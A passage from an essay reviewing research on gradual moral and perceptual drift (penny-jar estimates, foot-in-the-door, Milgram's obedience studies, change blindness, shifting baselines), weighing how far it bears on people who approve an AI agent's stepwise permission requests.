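The estimates also rose whether or not participants approved them, so someone who refused $11.21 in round 4 still saw $11.58 in round 5. By contrast, when a person refuses an agent's request, the file normally stays as it was, and the next request starts from there. Gino and Bazerman give approval rates only from round 11 on, so their figures don't show how many of the people who approved $14 had also approved the earlier increases. The claim about drift concerns people who accept each step, but the participants in these experiments may have refused many of the steps they saw.

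The approval rates for individual rounds are hard to explain. In Study 1, 26% of the gradual group approved an estimate of $14.02 in round 11, and 61% approved $14.01 in round 12. In Study 2 the figures were 27% and 59%. If the gradual increase made $14 acceptable, the round 11 estimate should have been nearly as easy to approve as the round 12 estimate, since it was only 43 cents above the one before. A reviewer whose reference point moves after each approval would find a second estimate of about $14 easier to approve, but about three quarters of this group had just rejected the first. Gino and Bazerman suggest that participants may have rewarded small violations or become less sensitive to repeated ones. Either process should have been well under way in the gradual group before round 11.

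One statistic in Study 2 doesn't fit its sample. Seventy-four people deciding in two rounds make 148 decisions, but the significance test is reported for 200. With 148, the published percentages give a chi-square of about 18 instead of the reported 24.1. That would still be strong evidence if the decisions were independent, but they weren't fully independent because each person made two. The discrepancy may be a slip, and correcting it doesn't overturn the result. The raw data would be needed to find its source.

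### A failed replication and missing data

In a note of 25 February 2025 on the Many Co-Authors page for Gino and Bazerman, Bazerman writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. He says he has "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them. He does not give the sample size or an effect estimate, and the link to the details is missing. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in an online atlas of replications, also lists one failed attempt to replicate the paper, but does not identify who made it.

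The missing numbers matter. A replication with 40 people that found half the original gap and one with 1,000 people that found no gap would probably both count as failures, but a substantial effect would remain quite possible after the first and be almost ruled out by the second. Bazerman's change of mind suggests that the result convinced someone who had good reason to hope for a different one, but that is weaker evidence than an estimate with its margin of error.

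He also states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the published results. This matters more because there are doubts about Gino's other work. According to The Atlantic, Harvard's internal report concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers. Gino denies this.

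The 2009 paper isn't one of the four. *Clusterfake*, by Data Colada, the bloggers who took the allegations to Harvard, covers a 2012 paper on signing forms. Fortune (2023) names two papers from 2014 and 2015 that *Psychological Science* retracted, and mentions another in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The journal that published the 2009 paper's penny-jar studies does not appear to have retracted them. FORRT's replication atlas marks the 2012 paper as retracted in its entry *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports*, but lists the 2009 paper without a mark.

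Harvard's findings remove much of the usual reason to trust unavailable data, though they don't show that the penny-jar data are false. The co-author can't vouch for the results, and a direct replication went against them, so the 52% and 24% are best read as what the paper claimed, not as an estimate of how reviewers behave.

### Sliding into one's own dishonesty

A larger group of experiments asks whether people slip by degrees into cheating themselves. Their results disagree, partly because researchers have varied different things.

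*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so straight away than when minor forms came first. The payoffs were the same on both routes, and differences in how participants evaluated the acts didn't explain the result. Other researchers can check the data, which are public, unlike those from the penny-jar experiments. The result is evidence against the idea that small steps always make a large one easier. One possible reason for it is that people who work up to a severe act have to justify their behavior repeatedly rather than once. A minor bribe may also satisfy or alarm a person enough to stop there.

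Welsh and colleagues, in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), reached the opposite conclusion. They gradually raised the potential for cheating for some participants and abruptly raised it for others, for example by increasing what a lie would earn. In the final period the incentives were identical, and the gradual group cheated the most. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people talk themselves out of feeling guilty. When asked just before the final opportunities to cheat, the gradual group agreed more with rationalisations of that kind. The effect weakened when participants first wrote down an outcome they badly wanted to avoid and how they planned to avoid it.

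Both teams compared a gradual route with a sudden one, but Welsh and colleagues raised the temptation to cheat, whereas Köbis and colleagues moved people from a minor form of corruption to a major one. An agent that asks for wider and wider permissions more closely resembles the bribery experiments by Köbis and colleagues in this respect, because the act itself grows.

Other studies show that dishonesty can increase over a series even when temptation doesn't grow. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) describes an experiment in which Garrett and colleagues (2016) gave people opportunities to cheat in random order. The lies grew larger over time, and the response of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, became weaker. That fits the idea that people get used to lying. But the experiment had no group that met the same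 temptation suddenly, so it can't show that approaching it in small steps makes a difference.

Reeck and Ariely's own pilot experiment has the same limit. Thirty-six students saw dots on either side of a line for one second and reported which side had more. They did this 100 times without pay and 100 times for money. In the paid trials, the answer "right" earned ten times as much as "left", whether or not it was correct. On trials with more dots on the left, they answered "right" 9% of the time without pay and 51% with it. By the end, 19 of the 36 were giving the better-paid answer every time. They started doing this at different points, from the third trial to the 89th, and then took about 0.4 seconds to answer instead of 0.7.

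The payments stayed the same throughout, so repetition was enough to produce the change, at least in some people. Effron and colleagues, whose experiments Reeck and Ariely also describe, found that people cheated more when they thought it was their last chance. Reeck and Ariely report that gradual change makes the switch to constant cheating more likely, but this comes from a new analysis of data that others had already published, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication of the original experiments.

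Someone who lies about the dots knows the right answer, whereas a reviewer often has to work out whether anything is wrong and can approve a bad step without feeling dishonest. The liar also chooses how far to go next, while a reviewer can only accept or refuse a step that someone else has chosen, and may not know what steps will follow. Guilt and self-justification, the main explanations for a slide into cheating, therefore apply much less to a reviewer who is merely mistaken.

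The two situations are more alike when the reviewer recognises a violation and gains from letting it pass. A developer with a deadline may know that 666 breaks the team's rule and approve it anyway so that the tests will run. The approval is then the developer's own misconduct, as it arguably was for the shuttle managers who kept waiving a constraint they understood. The experiments on cheating are relevant to such people but do not reliably predict the effect of small steps, because Köbis and Welsh disagree on its direction.

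### How much of the effect is left

These experiments don't show how much a gradual decline sways people who are judging someone else's work. The estimate of 0.86 is no longer supported, and Bazerman's note gives no replacement. The true effect may be much smaller, or zero. An experiment would need about 3,100 people, split evenly between the two conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of around 0.1. An effect of that size could matter to a company that handles millions of approvals, but it wouldn't support the claim that small steps can lead an ordinary person to approve almost anything.

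The failed replication is limited evidence about reviewers at work, though. The climb from $10 to $14 consisted of ten increases and, at six or seven seconds a decision, took little more than a minute of deciding. Someone who works with an agent all week may approve hundreds of actions, each building on the last, and may have given reasons for earlier approvals that are awkward to go back on. Those conditions could make drift stronger than it was in the laboratory. A written rule and a visible record of the starting point could make it weaker, since neither the jars nor the estimates gave participants anything firm to check against. A closer test would stop the climb whenever a participant refused, and would run long enough for people to forget where they began.

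## Experiments on requests that grow step by step

In the penny-jar studies, people judged somebody else's figure. An older and much larger body of experiments has tested whether people who have agreed to a small request become more willing to agree to a bigger one. Social psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Many separate teams have looked for it, so the evidence doesn't depend on one set of missing data.

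Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), which reports two field experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a man telephoned housewives and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house to go through the cupboards and list the products the family used. Some of the women had never heard from him before. He had called the rest three days earlier. Some of these women had answered eight questions about household soap, some had agreed to answer the questions but were not asked them, and some had only listened to him describe his organisation.

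The large request in the second experiment was for householders to allow a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. Two weeks earlier, a different person had made a small request of most of them, either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition. The small sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

| Large request | What came before it | People | Agreed |
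|---|---|---|---|
| Home survey | Nothing | 36 | 22% |
| Home survey | A call that only described the organisation | 36 | 28% |
| Home survey | Agreeing to answer questions | 36 | 33% |
| Home survey | Answering eight questions | 36 | 53% |
| Garden sign | Nothing | 24 | 17% |
| Garden sign | Small sign, safe driving | 25 | 76% |
| Garden sign | Petition, safe driving | 23 | 48% |
| Garden sign | Small sign, California's beauty | 21 | 48% |
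| Garden sign | Petition, California's beauty | 19 | 47% |

Within each experiment everyone faced the same final request, as in a gradual-versus-abrupt comparison, but the gradual route had only one earlier step. The 47% in the last row is more surprising than the 76% often quoted in textbooks. A petition about scenery has little to do with a sign about traffic, and different people made the two requests, yet householders who had agreed to the petition were far more willing to accept the sign.

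### A smaller effect than the first studies found

Later experiments found much smaller effects. Measured as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the effect was about 0.32 for answering the soap questions and about 0.59 for displaying the small road-safety sign. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) pooled the research in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* and found an effect of 0.17 under the conditions most favourable to the technique. If half of all people agree overall, a correlation of 0.17 means that 58% agree after a smaller first request and 42% agree without one. A year earlier, Beaman and colleagues had reported in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction.

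According to Dillard and colleagues, the technique works only if the topic is prosocial, such as a charity or a public cause. The time between the requests made no difference on average, but getting an incentive for granting the first one did. A request to widen access to a settings file isn't prosocial, so even the figure of 0.17 may be too high for someone supervising an agent.

The effect can also reverse. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the larger request came immediately or two days after the small one, and whether it came from the same person or someone new. Three of the four combinations raised compliance above that of a control group, but the technique backfired when the same person asked again immediately. Delay may seem not to matter in averages over many studies because it matters only when the same person makes both requests.

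An AI agent is that kind of requester, because it comes back within minutes with another request. Taken alone, this experiment suggests that people would get harder to persuade as the requests went on. But Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, makes an exception for second requests that continue the first, as when an interviewer who has had a few answers asks for a few more. An agent's steps on a single task are usually continuations, so a reviewer may never feel that the agent is asking a new favour.

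### What a first yes changes

Burger's review lists six processes that a small request may set off: self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, reactance (the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom) and the reasons people give themselves for having agreed. He argues that some raise compliance and others lower it, so the same technique can succeed in one study and fail in the next. This account is plausible, but it can explain almost any result after the fact.

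Freedman and Fraser favoured the explanation psychologists now call self-perception, that people infer what they are like from what they do. Someone who has signed a petition starts to think of herself as a person who helps with such things, so she is more likely to agree to the next request. This would explain why the effect held even when the first request was about scenery and the second about traffic. It would also explain why incentives matter, because people who were paid for a favour can attribute it to the payment.

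Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, tested how agreeing to or refusing one request affects the response to a later one. They telephoned 30 people with a request that nearly everyone grants, to answer eight survey questions, and 32 others with one that nearly everyone refuses, to answer 50. Another organisation later asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who had received no earlier call, those who had agreed complied more often, and those who had refused complied less often. The lower compliance after a refusal is hard to explain by friendliness towards the caller, but it is what one would expect if people draw conclusions from their own behaviour.

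*Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (Burger and Guadagno, 2003) describes a study in which students first signed a letter asking the president to help the homeless, and a few days later a caller invited them to join a food drive. Signing the letter made students more likely to agree to the second request only if they had a clear idea of who they were. This modestly supports the explanation that agreeing to a small request changes how people see themselves, which makes them more willing to agree to a larger one. But Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured self-perception directly and found that a first request could make people see themselves as more helpful without making them any readier to grant the second.

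On the consistency account, people may agree to a later request simply because they dislike contradicting what they did before, even if their self-image hasn't changed. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) built a questionnaire to measure how much people care about being consistent, and found the foot-in-the-door effect among those who scored high. Few experiments can separate this account from self-perception, because under either one, someone who has just signed a petition has reason to sign the next. The two accounts predict different results when the requests concern different causes. Refusing to put up a traffic sign doesn't contradict signing a petition about scenery, so Freedman and Fraser's last row favours self-perception, though that group had only 19 people.

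People might also comply because of their relationship with the requester. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Requests* suggests that granting one favour can create trust in the requester, compassion or a sense of commitment. This probably happens with salespeople, but it can't be necessary for the effect, which still occurred when the requester changed in both the garden-sign study and the one by Chartrand and colleagues.

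Requests that grow step by step may increase compliance even when no person makes them. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), Guéguen and Jacob invited 1,008 people to a charity's website. Some visitors saw a request to sign a petition before a request to donate, and the others saw only the donation request. Those who saw the petition first complied more with the donation request. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to clicking on an approval prompt, but it needs an independent repeat. Nick Brown and James Heathers have since questioned results in several of Guéguen's other papers, and a journal has retracted at least one.

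### Thirty switches, fifteen volts apart

The best-known experiments with a long series of requests are Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began at Yale in the early 1960s. Each participant played the role of teacher and sat at a machine with 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts. Each time a learner made a mistake in a memory test, the teacher had to give him a shock one switch higher than the last. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor, but the teacher didn't know that. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat responded with four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

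Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, give the famous figure of 65% of participants going to 450 volts in Milgram's baseline condition, which is among the higher results. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went that far.

Steven Gilbert argued in 1981, in *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies*, that the gradual steps produced much of this obedience. A 15-volt shock is very mild, so the participant agrees to give it. Each later switch adds only 15 volts, so someone who gave the last shock has no obvious reason to refuse the next. A participant who wants to stop at 300 volts has to explain why 300 is wrong when 285 was acceptable a minute ago, and there is no natural place to stop in the sequence. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, describe this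 as a "multiple foot-in-the-door". They apply the idea to history, suggesting that Germans who had painted a star on a Jewish shop window found it easier to throw a stone through it, and later to do far worse.

Milgram asked people in advance how far they would go. Their average answer was about 146 volts, according to *Shock Treatment* (2015), while participants in the corresponding experiments went to about 345 on average. These forecasts, like an approval log, don't show whether people would refuse the largest request if it came first. People who underestimate how far they will follow a professor through 30 steps may equally underestimate how readily they would give one severe shock if he told them to. Researchers have to ask for the severe shock at the start to find out whether the steps make a difference.

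Milgram never varied the size of the steps between shocks. Haslam and colleagues coded his conditions on 14 properties of the people involved, their relations and the setting, but step size isn't one of them. They found that eight of the properties affected obedience, including how directive the experimenter was and how close the learner sat. Milgram could show that moving the experimenter out of the room mattered, but the steps were the same in every condition, so comparing conditions can't show how important they were.

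In one variant of his obedience experiment, Milgram let 40 participants choose the shock level for each mistake, and 38 never went above 150 volts. This suggests that small steps alone don't lead many people to give stronger shocks. Someone also has to keep asking for the next step, as an agent does when it proposes its own actions.

### The step where people stop

Dominic Packer (2008) reviewed eight of Milgram's experiments and found that in every one, participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. If participants compared each shock only with the one before, there would be no reason for refusals to cluster at one switch. The learner's cries of pain grow louder at other switches, but Packer found no link between those increases and refusal. He concluded that the people who stopped saw the learner's right to quit as overriding the experimenter's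 orders.

This step adds the same number of volts as each of the other 29, but it turns a volunteer who is in pain into a man held against his will. People may overlook how far a quantity has grown in small steps and still notice a change in kind.

In 2009, Jerry Burger ran a milder version of the experiment that stopped at that switch. Participants went up to 150 volts and heard the learner's demand to be let out, and Burger ended the session once it was clear whether they would continue. Uzelac and Yang report that 70% were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable condition, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Burger chose the 150-volt cut-off because 33 of the 40 participants in Milgram's condition went past that point, and 26 of those 33 went on to 450 volts.

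The figure of 26 out of 33 has at least two possible explanations. Carrying on past the learner's protest may have committed people to finishing, or the most reluctant may have already left, leaving people who were likely to finish anyway. We can't distinguish between these explanations from Milgram's records. A log in which refusals become rarer as the steps get worse is ambiguous in the same way if reluctant reviewers handed the job to someone else early on.

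Refusals don't always cluster at 150 volts either. *Shock Treatment* describes a restaging in which 14 actors stayed in character as participants, and all went to at least 195 volts.

### One severe shock instead of a series

Psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb ran the missing comparison and published it in 2016 as *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks*. If Gilbert was right, people who had reached a strong shock switch by switch should have given it much more often than people told to give it straight away. The experiment did not support this prediction. A year later, they cited it when writing that Gilbert's interpretation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet".

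Their 2017 experiment on revenge illustrates the procedure. Forty people answered a newspaper advertisement and received 50 złoty, about $12.50, which they could keep even if they left. Each felt a 45-volt sample shock. The learner grunted at the first three switches and cried out at the later ones, and the session ended at the tenth, 150 volts. Half of the participants believed that they would change places with the learner afterwards, which should have given them a selfish reason to be gentle, but it made no measurable difference. Seventeen of 20 pressed all ten switches in the ordinary version, and 18 of 20 did when they expected to change places. The other five refused at the fourth, seventh or eighth switch, and those who finished hardly needed prompting.

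Almost everyone obeyed in the graded version, so a comparison has plenty of room to show a lower rate for the single shock. However, the 2016 test also used the ten-switch procedure, so it does not show whether gradual steps matter between 150 and 450 volts, where Gilbert's argument is most needed. Groups in these laboratories are also small enough that a modest effect of gradation could go unnoticed. In a later experiment by Grzyb and Doliński (2025), *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 4 of 40 ordinary participants refused to finish, compared with 9 of 40 who had first helped the learner to study. Even that difference, 10% against 22.5%, was not statistically significant.

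Burger, writing in The Psychologist, puts small increments in shock first among four features of Milgram's experiments that made it hard to disobey. The others are unclear responsibility, an unfamiliar situation and too little time to think. These three would also affect someone told to give one severe shock at the outset, so they may be enough to produce obedience without the small increments.

### Obeying without being persuaded

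Research in Milgram's archive makes it even harder to attribute the compliance to any one feature of his procedure. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) draws on work by Nestar Russell, who found that Milgram repeatedly revised the procedure until it produced high compliance. That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but because he tuned the procedure as a whole, the results don't show which parts produced the compliance. The recordings also show the experimenter going beyond the four scripted prods and arguing with people who wanted to stop. Some participants counted as having gone through 30 small steps had tried to stop and been talked out of it.

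Others may not have believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed a follow-up survey that Milgram had left unpublished and found that participants who thought the learner was really suffering were more likely to disobey. Doubt could well grow during a session, since a university is unlikely to let a man scream and then fall silent without stepping in. Someone who continues because he has concluded that the shocks are fake hasn't changed his standard for hurting people.

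The recordings suggest that standards did not drift among participants who believed the shocks were real. Uzelac and Yang describe participants who sweated, trembled and stuttered, and who stressed the right answer as they read out the choices, to spare the learner another shock. If their reference point had risen with the voltage, they should have found 300 volts about as acceptable as 285 and grown calmer. Instead, they evidently thought 300 volts was terrible and gave the shock anyway. In signal detection terms, they correctly detected the problem but did not act on it.

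There are several explanations for why participants carried on. Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state" in which they no longer feel responsible, but this fits badly with participants' efforts to help. Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) propose "engaged followership", in which participants carried on because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals. In line with this, prods that appealed to the value of the research worked better than prods that sounded like orders. Grzyb and Doliński (2025) dispute engaged followership, noting among other things that people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the study as commercial market testing.

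A plainer explanation is that defying someone to his face is unpleasant. The same paper reports an analysis that sorted Milgram's conditions by whether participants had to confront the experimenter to stop. An average of 55% went to the end in conditions that required a confrontation, compared with 11% in those that didn't. The steps were 15 volts in both kinds of condition, so step size doesn't explain the gap. The conditions also differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the unpleasantness of confrontation.

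### From switches to approvals

Someone who supervises an agent can click "deny" without confronting anybody. That removes what was probably the strongest pressure in Milgram's laboratory, and if the 11% is any guide, far fewer people would go on against their own judgement. An agent doesn't usually argue after a refusal either, though one that explains why it can't finish the task without the permission is acting somewhat like the experimenter who appealed to science, and reviewers usually want the task finished too.

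However, people may go further when someone else carries out the act. In one of Milgram's conditions, a second person pressed the switches while the participant only read out the test, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end, the 92.5% that Uzelac and Yang give as the top of his range. A reviewer is in a similar position, since the agent changes the file. On the other hand, agreeing to do something seems to affect people less than doing it. In Freedman and Fraser's experiment, 33% of the housewives who had only agreed to answer questions accepted the home survey, compared with 53% of those who had answered them, although with 36 in each group that difference could be due to chance. Self-perception is therefore a weak explanation for drift in someone who clicks "approve" all day, because people can infer little about themselves from a single click.

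How the effect changes with the number of requests is a larger unknown. Most researchers make one smaller request before the target request, Goldman and colleagues (1981) made two, and Milgram used 30 switches. These series are too short to show whether an effect of 0.17 would build up over 300 approvals or be exhausted by the third. Long series also involve processes that a pair of phone calls can't produce, such as habituation to the prompt itself.

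The mechanism most likely to apply to reviewers is Gilbert's version of consistency with one's own last decision. It can work without a requester in the room or any act beyond the decision, as long as each new request is so similar to the last that the reviewer has no reason to refuse it after approving the previous one. A test of Gilbert's argument didn't support it, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect than the argument suggests. But participants in that test had an experimenter to obey whether or not the requests grew in steps. Without an experimenter, consistency might account for more of whatever compliance remains.

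The effect should also be limited to requests that the reviewer sees as related. Approving a change to a file's permissions doesn't commit a reviewer to approving a payment, and an agent's work on a busy day is mostly a mix of such unrelated requests. Within a series of similar requests, Packer's finding suggests that people will balk when the kind of request visibly changes. In the permissions example, that change comes early, at the move from 640 to 644, which first opens the file to people outside the group. The reviewer may not notice it, because only one digit changes, from 0 to 4, whereas Milgram's learner shouted at the equivalent point.

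## Experiments and surveys on noticing slow change

How large a change must be before a person notices it depends on how much was there to begin with. Psychologists call the smallest detectable change the difference threshold, or just-noticeable difference, and usually define it as the change that people detect half the time. In the nineteenth century Ernst Heinrich Weber found that, over a wide range, this threshold is a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount. Weber's law puts it as

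ΔI = k × I

where I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference, and k is a constant that varies with the sense and the task.

Suppose that k is 0.05 for the weight of a shopping bag, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Someone holding a 1 kg bag will notice an extra 50 g about half the time, but with a 2 kg bag it takes 100 g. If the 1 kg bag is repeatedly swapped for one that is 2% heavier, no single swap reaches the threshold. Yet after 50 swaps the bag weighs 1.02⁵⁰ kg, or about 2.7 kg, which is about 20 successive thresholds above the starting weight. Anyone who lifted the first bag and then the last would feel the difference. The final swap adds about 53 g, which is more than the threshold for the original bag.

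As in the moving-reference model, this works only if the person compares each bag with the previous one. If they keep the first bag in the other hand, the difference passes the threshold by the third swap, when it reaches 6%.

People can also sometimes notice a change that is below the threshold. If a person has a 3% chance of noticing any one swap, and the chances are independent, the chance of noticing at least one in 50 is 78%. But a person who notices one swap learns only that the bag is slightly heavier than the last one, which sounds harmless, and learns nothing about the other 49 swaps.

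### Scenes that change over seconds

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in something one is looking at. In the early experiments, a blink, a film cut or a flash of blank screen hid the moment of change. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested whether a gradual change could go unnoticed without such a disruption. They showed people photographs that dissolved into an altered version over 12 seconds, in 144 frames. In one experiment, an object such as a chimney faded into or out of the picture. In the other, an object or area changed colour. Afterwards, people clicked where they thought the change had happened.

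Other participants saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered picture. Nine people saw the two versions swapped instantly. Another group saw only one picture of each pair and guessed what might change.

| What changed | Found, gradual | Found, after a blank | Found, instant swap | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or disappeared | 64% | 57% | 97% | 16% |
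| An object or area changed colour | 31% | 41% | 92% | 20% |

A person who has seen no change can still click in the right place by guessing. If people who missed a change guessed as well as the guessing group did, participants actually saw about 57% of the gradual object changes and only 14% of the gradual colour changes. The gradual and blank-screen groups had 11 to 13 people each, but everyone judged about 60 pictures.

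These people knew that something would change and were searching for it, but they didn't know where to look and missed the changes. According to Simons and colleagues, anyone who attended to the right spot could see the change under way, so it was not below the threshold in Weber's sense. It just didn't attract attention. The size of the altered area made no measurable difference to whether people found the change.

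Simons and colleagues suspect that people expect to notice a visible change as it happens, so they don't memorise the picture. Those who expect a blank screen know that they will have to remember what came before it, which might explain why they did better with colours. One participant in a pilot study, on her own initiative, studied the opening picture, shut her eyes until the end, and then compared what she saw with what she remembered.

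Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) later put the slow change in plain view in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*. A large object or surface in the middle of a cartoon, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds, and one to three other things in the scene changed within a second. The researchers told viewers to look for possible changes in the image. Of 923 people who each watched one video, 12% reported the slow change, while viewers reported 44% of the quick ones.

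The colours were easy to tell apart. In three of the videos, none of the 50 viewers noticed yellow turning slowly into orange. When the researchers made the same colours change quickly, nearly 80% of a new group noticed.

Quick changes might have distracted people from the slow one, so Frey and colleagues ran another experiment without the quick changes. Fifty-eight people watched three videos each and caught 4 of the 174 slow changes. Across the experiments with several videos per person, nobody who caught one slow change caught another later. Only eight people caught any, though, so this is weak evidence about whether catching one slow change helps a viewer catch the next.

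The researchers were trying to make videos that hid a change, so these figures don't measure how often people miss slow changes in general. When they showed each person five videos in a row, they used designs that had fooled everyone before. Even in the first experiment, the share who noticed ranged from almost nobody when yellow became orange to about a quarter when blue became yellow. The comparison with sudden change is more informative than any single rate, because the starting and final colours were the same in both cases.

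People miss slow changes in faces too, although they usually watch faces closely. Frey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 15% of participants noticed a gradual change in emotional faces.

### Losing the past or misjudging the present

Viewers might not realise at the end of the video that the car used to be yellow because their memory of it changed along with the scene. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated a view of a natural scene one degree at a time, and people often mistook a clearly different viewpoint for the original. Those who had missed the rotation reliably noticed a change when the scene returned to its first position in a single step. A reviewer whose memory worked this way might approve every step from 600 to 666 and then question a request to go back to 600.

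*Memory representations during slow change blindness*, by Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), suggests that viewers of a slowly changing colour keep a precise but short-lived memory of its recent stages and a longer-lasting memory that is too coarse to tell stages apart. Viewers would therefore learn little by comparing the two, because neither records the starting colour exactly.

A more recent experiment points to a different error. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed each viewer a cartoon couch that slowly changed hue and stopped at a random moment within 40 seconds. The viewer then picked the couch's colour from a colour wheel. In one version the question appeared while the couch was still on the screen, and 43 of 198 people (22%) said afterwards that they had noticed a change. The chosen colours were biased towards the couch's earlier colours,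 and the bias grew as the couch changed further. People who had noticed nothing picked a colour close to the starting one, although they had just been looking at the later one, and their choice didn't reliably depend on how far the couch had changed.

Frey and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, a tendency for what people see now to be pulled towards what they saw a moment ago. They describe a similar effect that Manassi and Whitney reported for faces in 2022. Viewers who had watched a face slowly grow older underestimated its final age, and those who had watched one grow younger overestimated it.

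The two errors are easy to confuse because both make the change seem smaller than it is. A viewer whose memory has changed along with the scene sees the present correctly but no longer remembers the original, and needs to see it again. If perception lags instead, the viewer remembers the original fairly well but misjudges the current state, and needs a fresh look at it. These experiments don't establish which error is more common, since one used a scene that turned in steps and the other a colour that changed continuously.

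In a further experiment, Frey and Whitney did get people to look afresh, by turning the couch into a boat of the same colour at the moment of the question. The average error fell from about 18 degrees on the colour wheel to about 6. The share who said they had noticed a change rose to 53%, but Frey and Whitney concede that some of these people may have meant the change from couch to boat.

Twelve people in the laboratory did the task many times, so they knew that the hue would change, but they still chose colours biased towards earlier hues.

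### Baselines that move over years

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly proposed that researchers in his field make a related mistake, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation, he argued, treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as natural and measures later losses from there. Since each generation starts with smaller stocks than the last, the profession may after several generations accept a badly depleted sea as normal, though no one person has seen the whole decline.

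Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested the idea by interviewing three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, where stocks had fallen steeply. Older fishers named many more species and fishing grounds as depleted than younger ones did.

Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009) distinguished two processes behind such shifts. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn about the conditions older people once saw. In personal amnesia, people who saw the earlier conditions forget them and come to believe that current conditions have always existed. Papworth and colleagues also required evidence that the environment had changed in the way people described, because a difference between age groups could otherwise just mean that older people remember their youth too fondly.

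The survey in the Gulf of California is evidence that memory of past conditions is lost between generations. A young fisher who has never seen a large catch hasn't drifted from any earlier standard. The older fishers could still describe what had disappeared, which is evidence against personal amnesia, at least for changes that large and that important to their livelihood. Forgetting within a career is the closer parallel for one person approving an agent's actions. Loss between generations becomes relevant when the job passes to someone new, as it did at NASA during the O-ring years.

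Comments about the weather offer a way to estimate how fast people's baseline for normal weather moves. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how often people mentioned the weather on Twitter. They used 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and matched them by place and week with temperature records going back to 1981. They judged how unusual the weather was by comparing it with the average for the same week in 1981–1990.

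People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded as that weather recurred. In cold conditions, a week 3°C colder than in the 1980s drew extra comment at first, but not once the place had had such weather for more than five years in a row. The effect faded even sooner for unusual humid heat, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern fits a baseline based on the weather two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most.

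Steady warming barely shows when measured against a baseline like that. If the baseline lies four years back on average and the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, every year seems only 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years have added 4°C. Ordinary variation in the weather can easily hide a difference that small. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions projections, 26% of the years in this century came out cooler than people would expect.

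However, the weather still bothered people. Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of posts that didn't mention it. Unusual cold in cold conditions and unusual heat in humid ones made those posts more negative, and they found no sign that this effect weakened, even after five to ten years. Like Milgram's participants, who trembled but kept pressing the switches, these people were still troubled by something they no longer objected to aloud. A reviewer who stops commenting on an agent's broad permissions may also still be uneasy about them, so a lack of comments is a poor measure of what the reviewer considers acceptable.

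The estimate of two to eight years needs some caution. The posts cover less than three years, so the study can't track how anyone's baseline changes. Instead, it compares places and seasons with different temperature histories, and some of the people posting will have moved to those places recently. Counting posts also measures what people find worth mentioning, which isn't quite the same as what they find normal. People may remember the old winters well but stop posting about the new ones because they have nothing more to say.

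### Graphs that turn a slope into a jump

A different display might make slow change easier to see. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this with 799 people in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Participants read about a fictional town known for its chilly winters and ice skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

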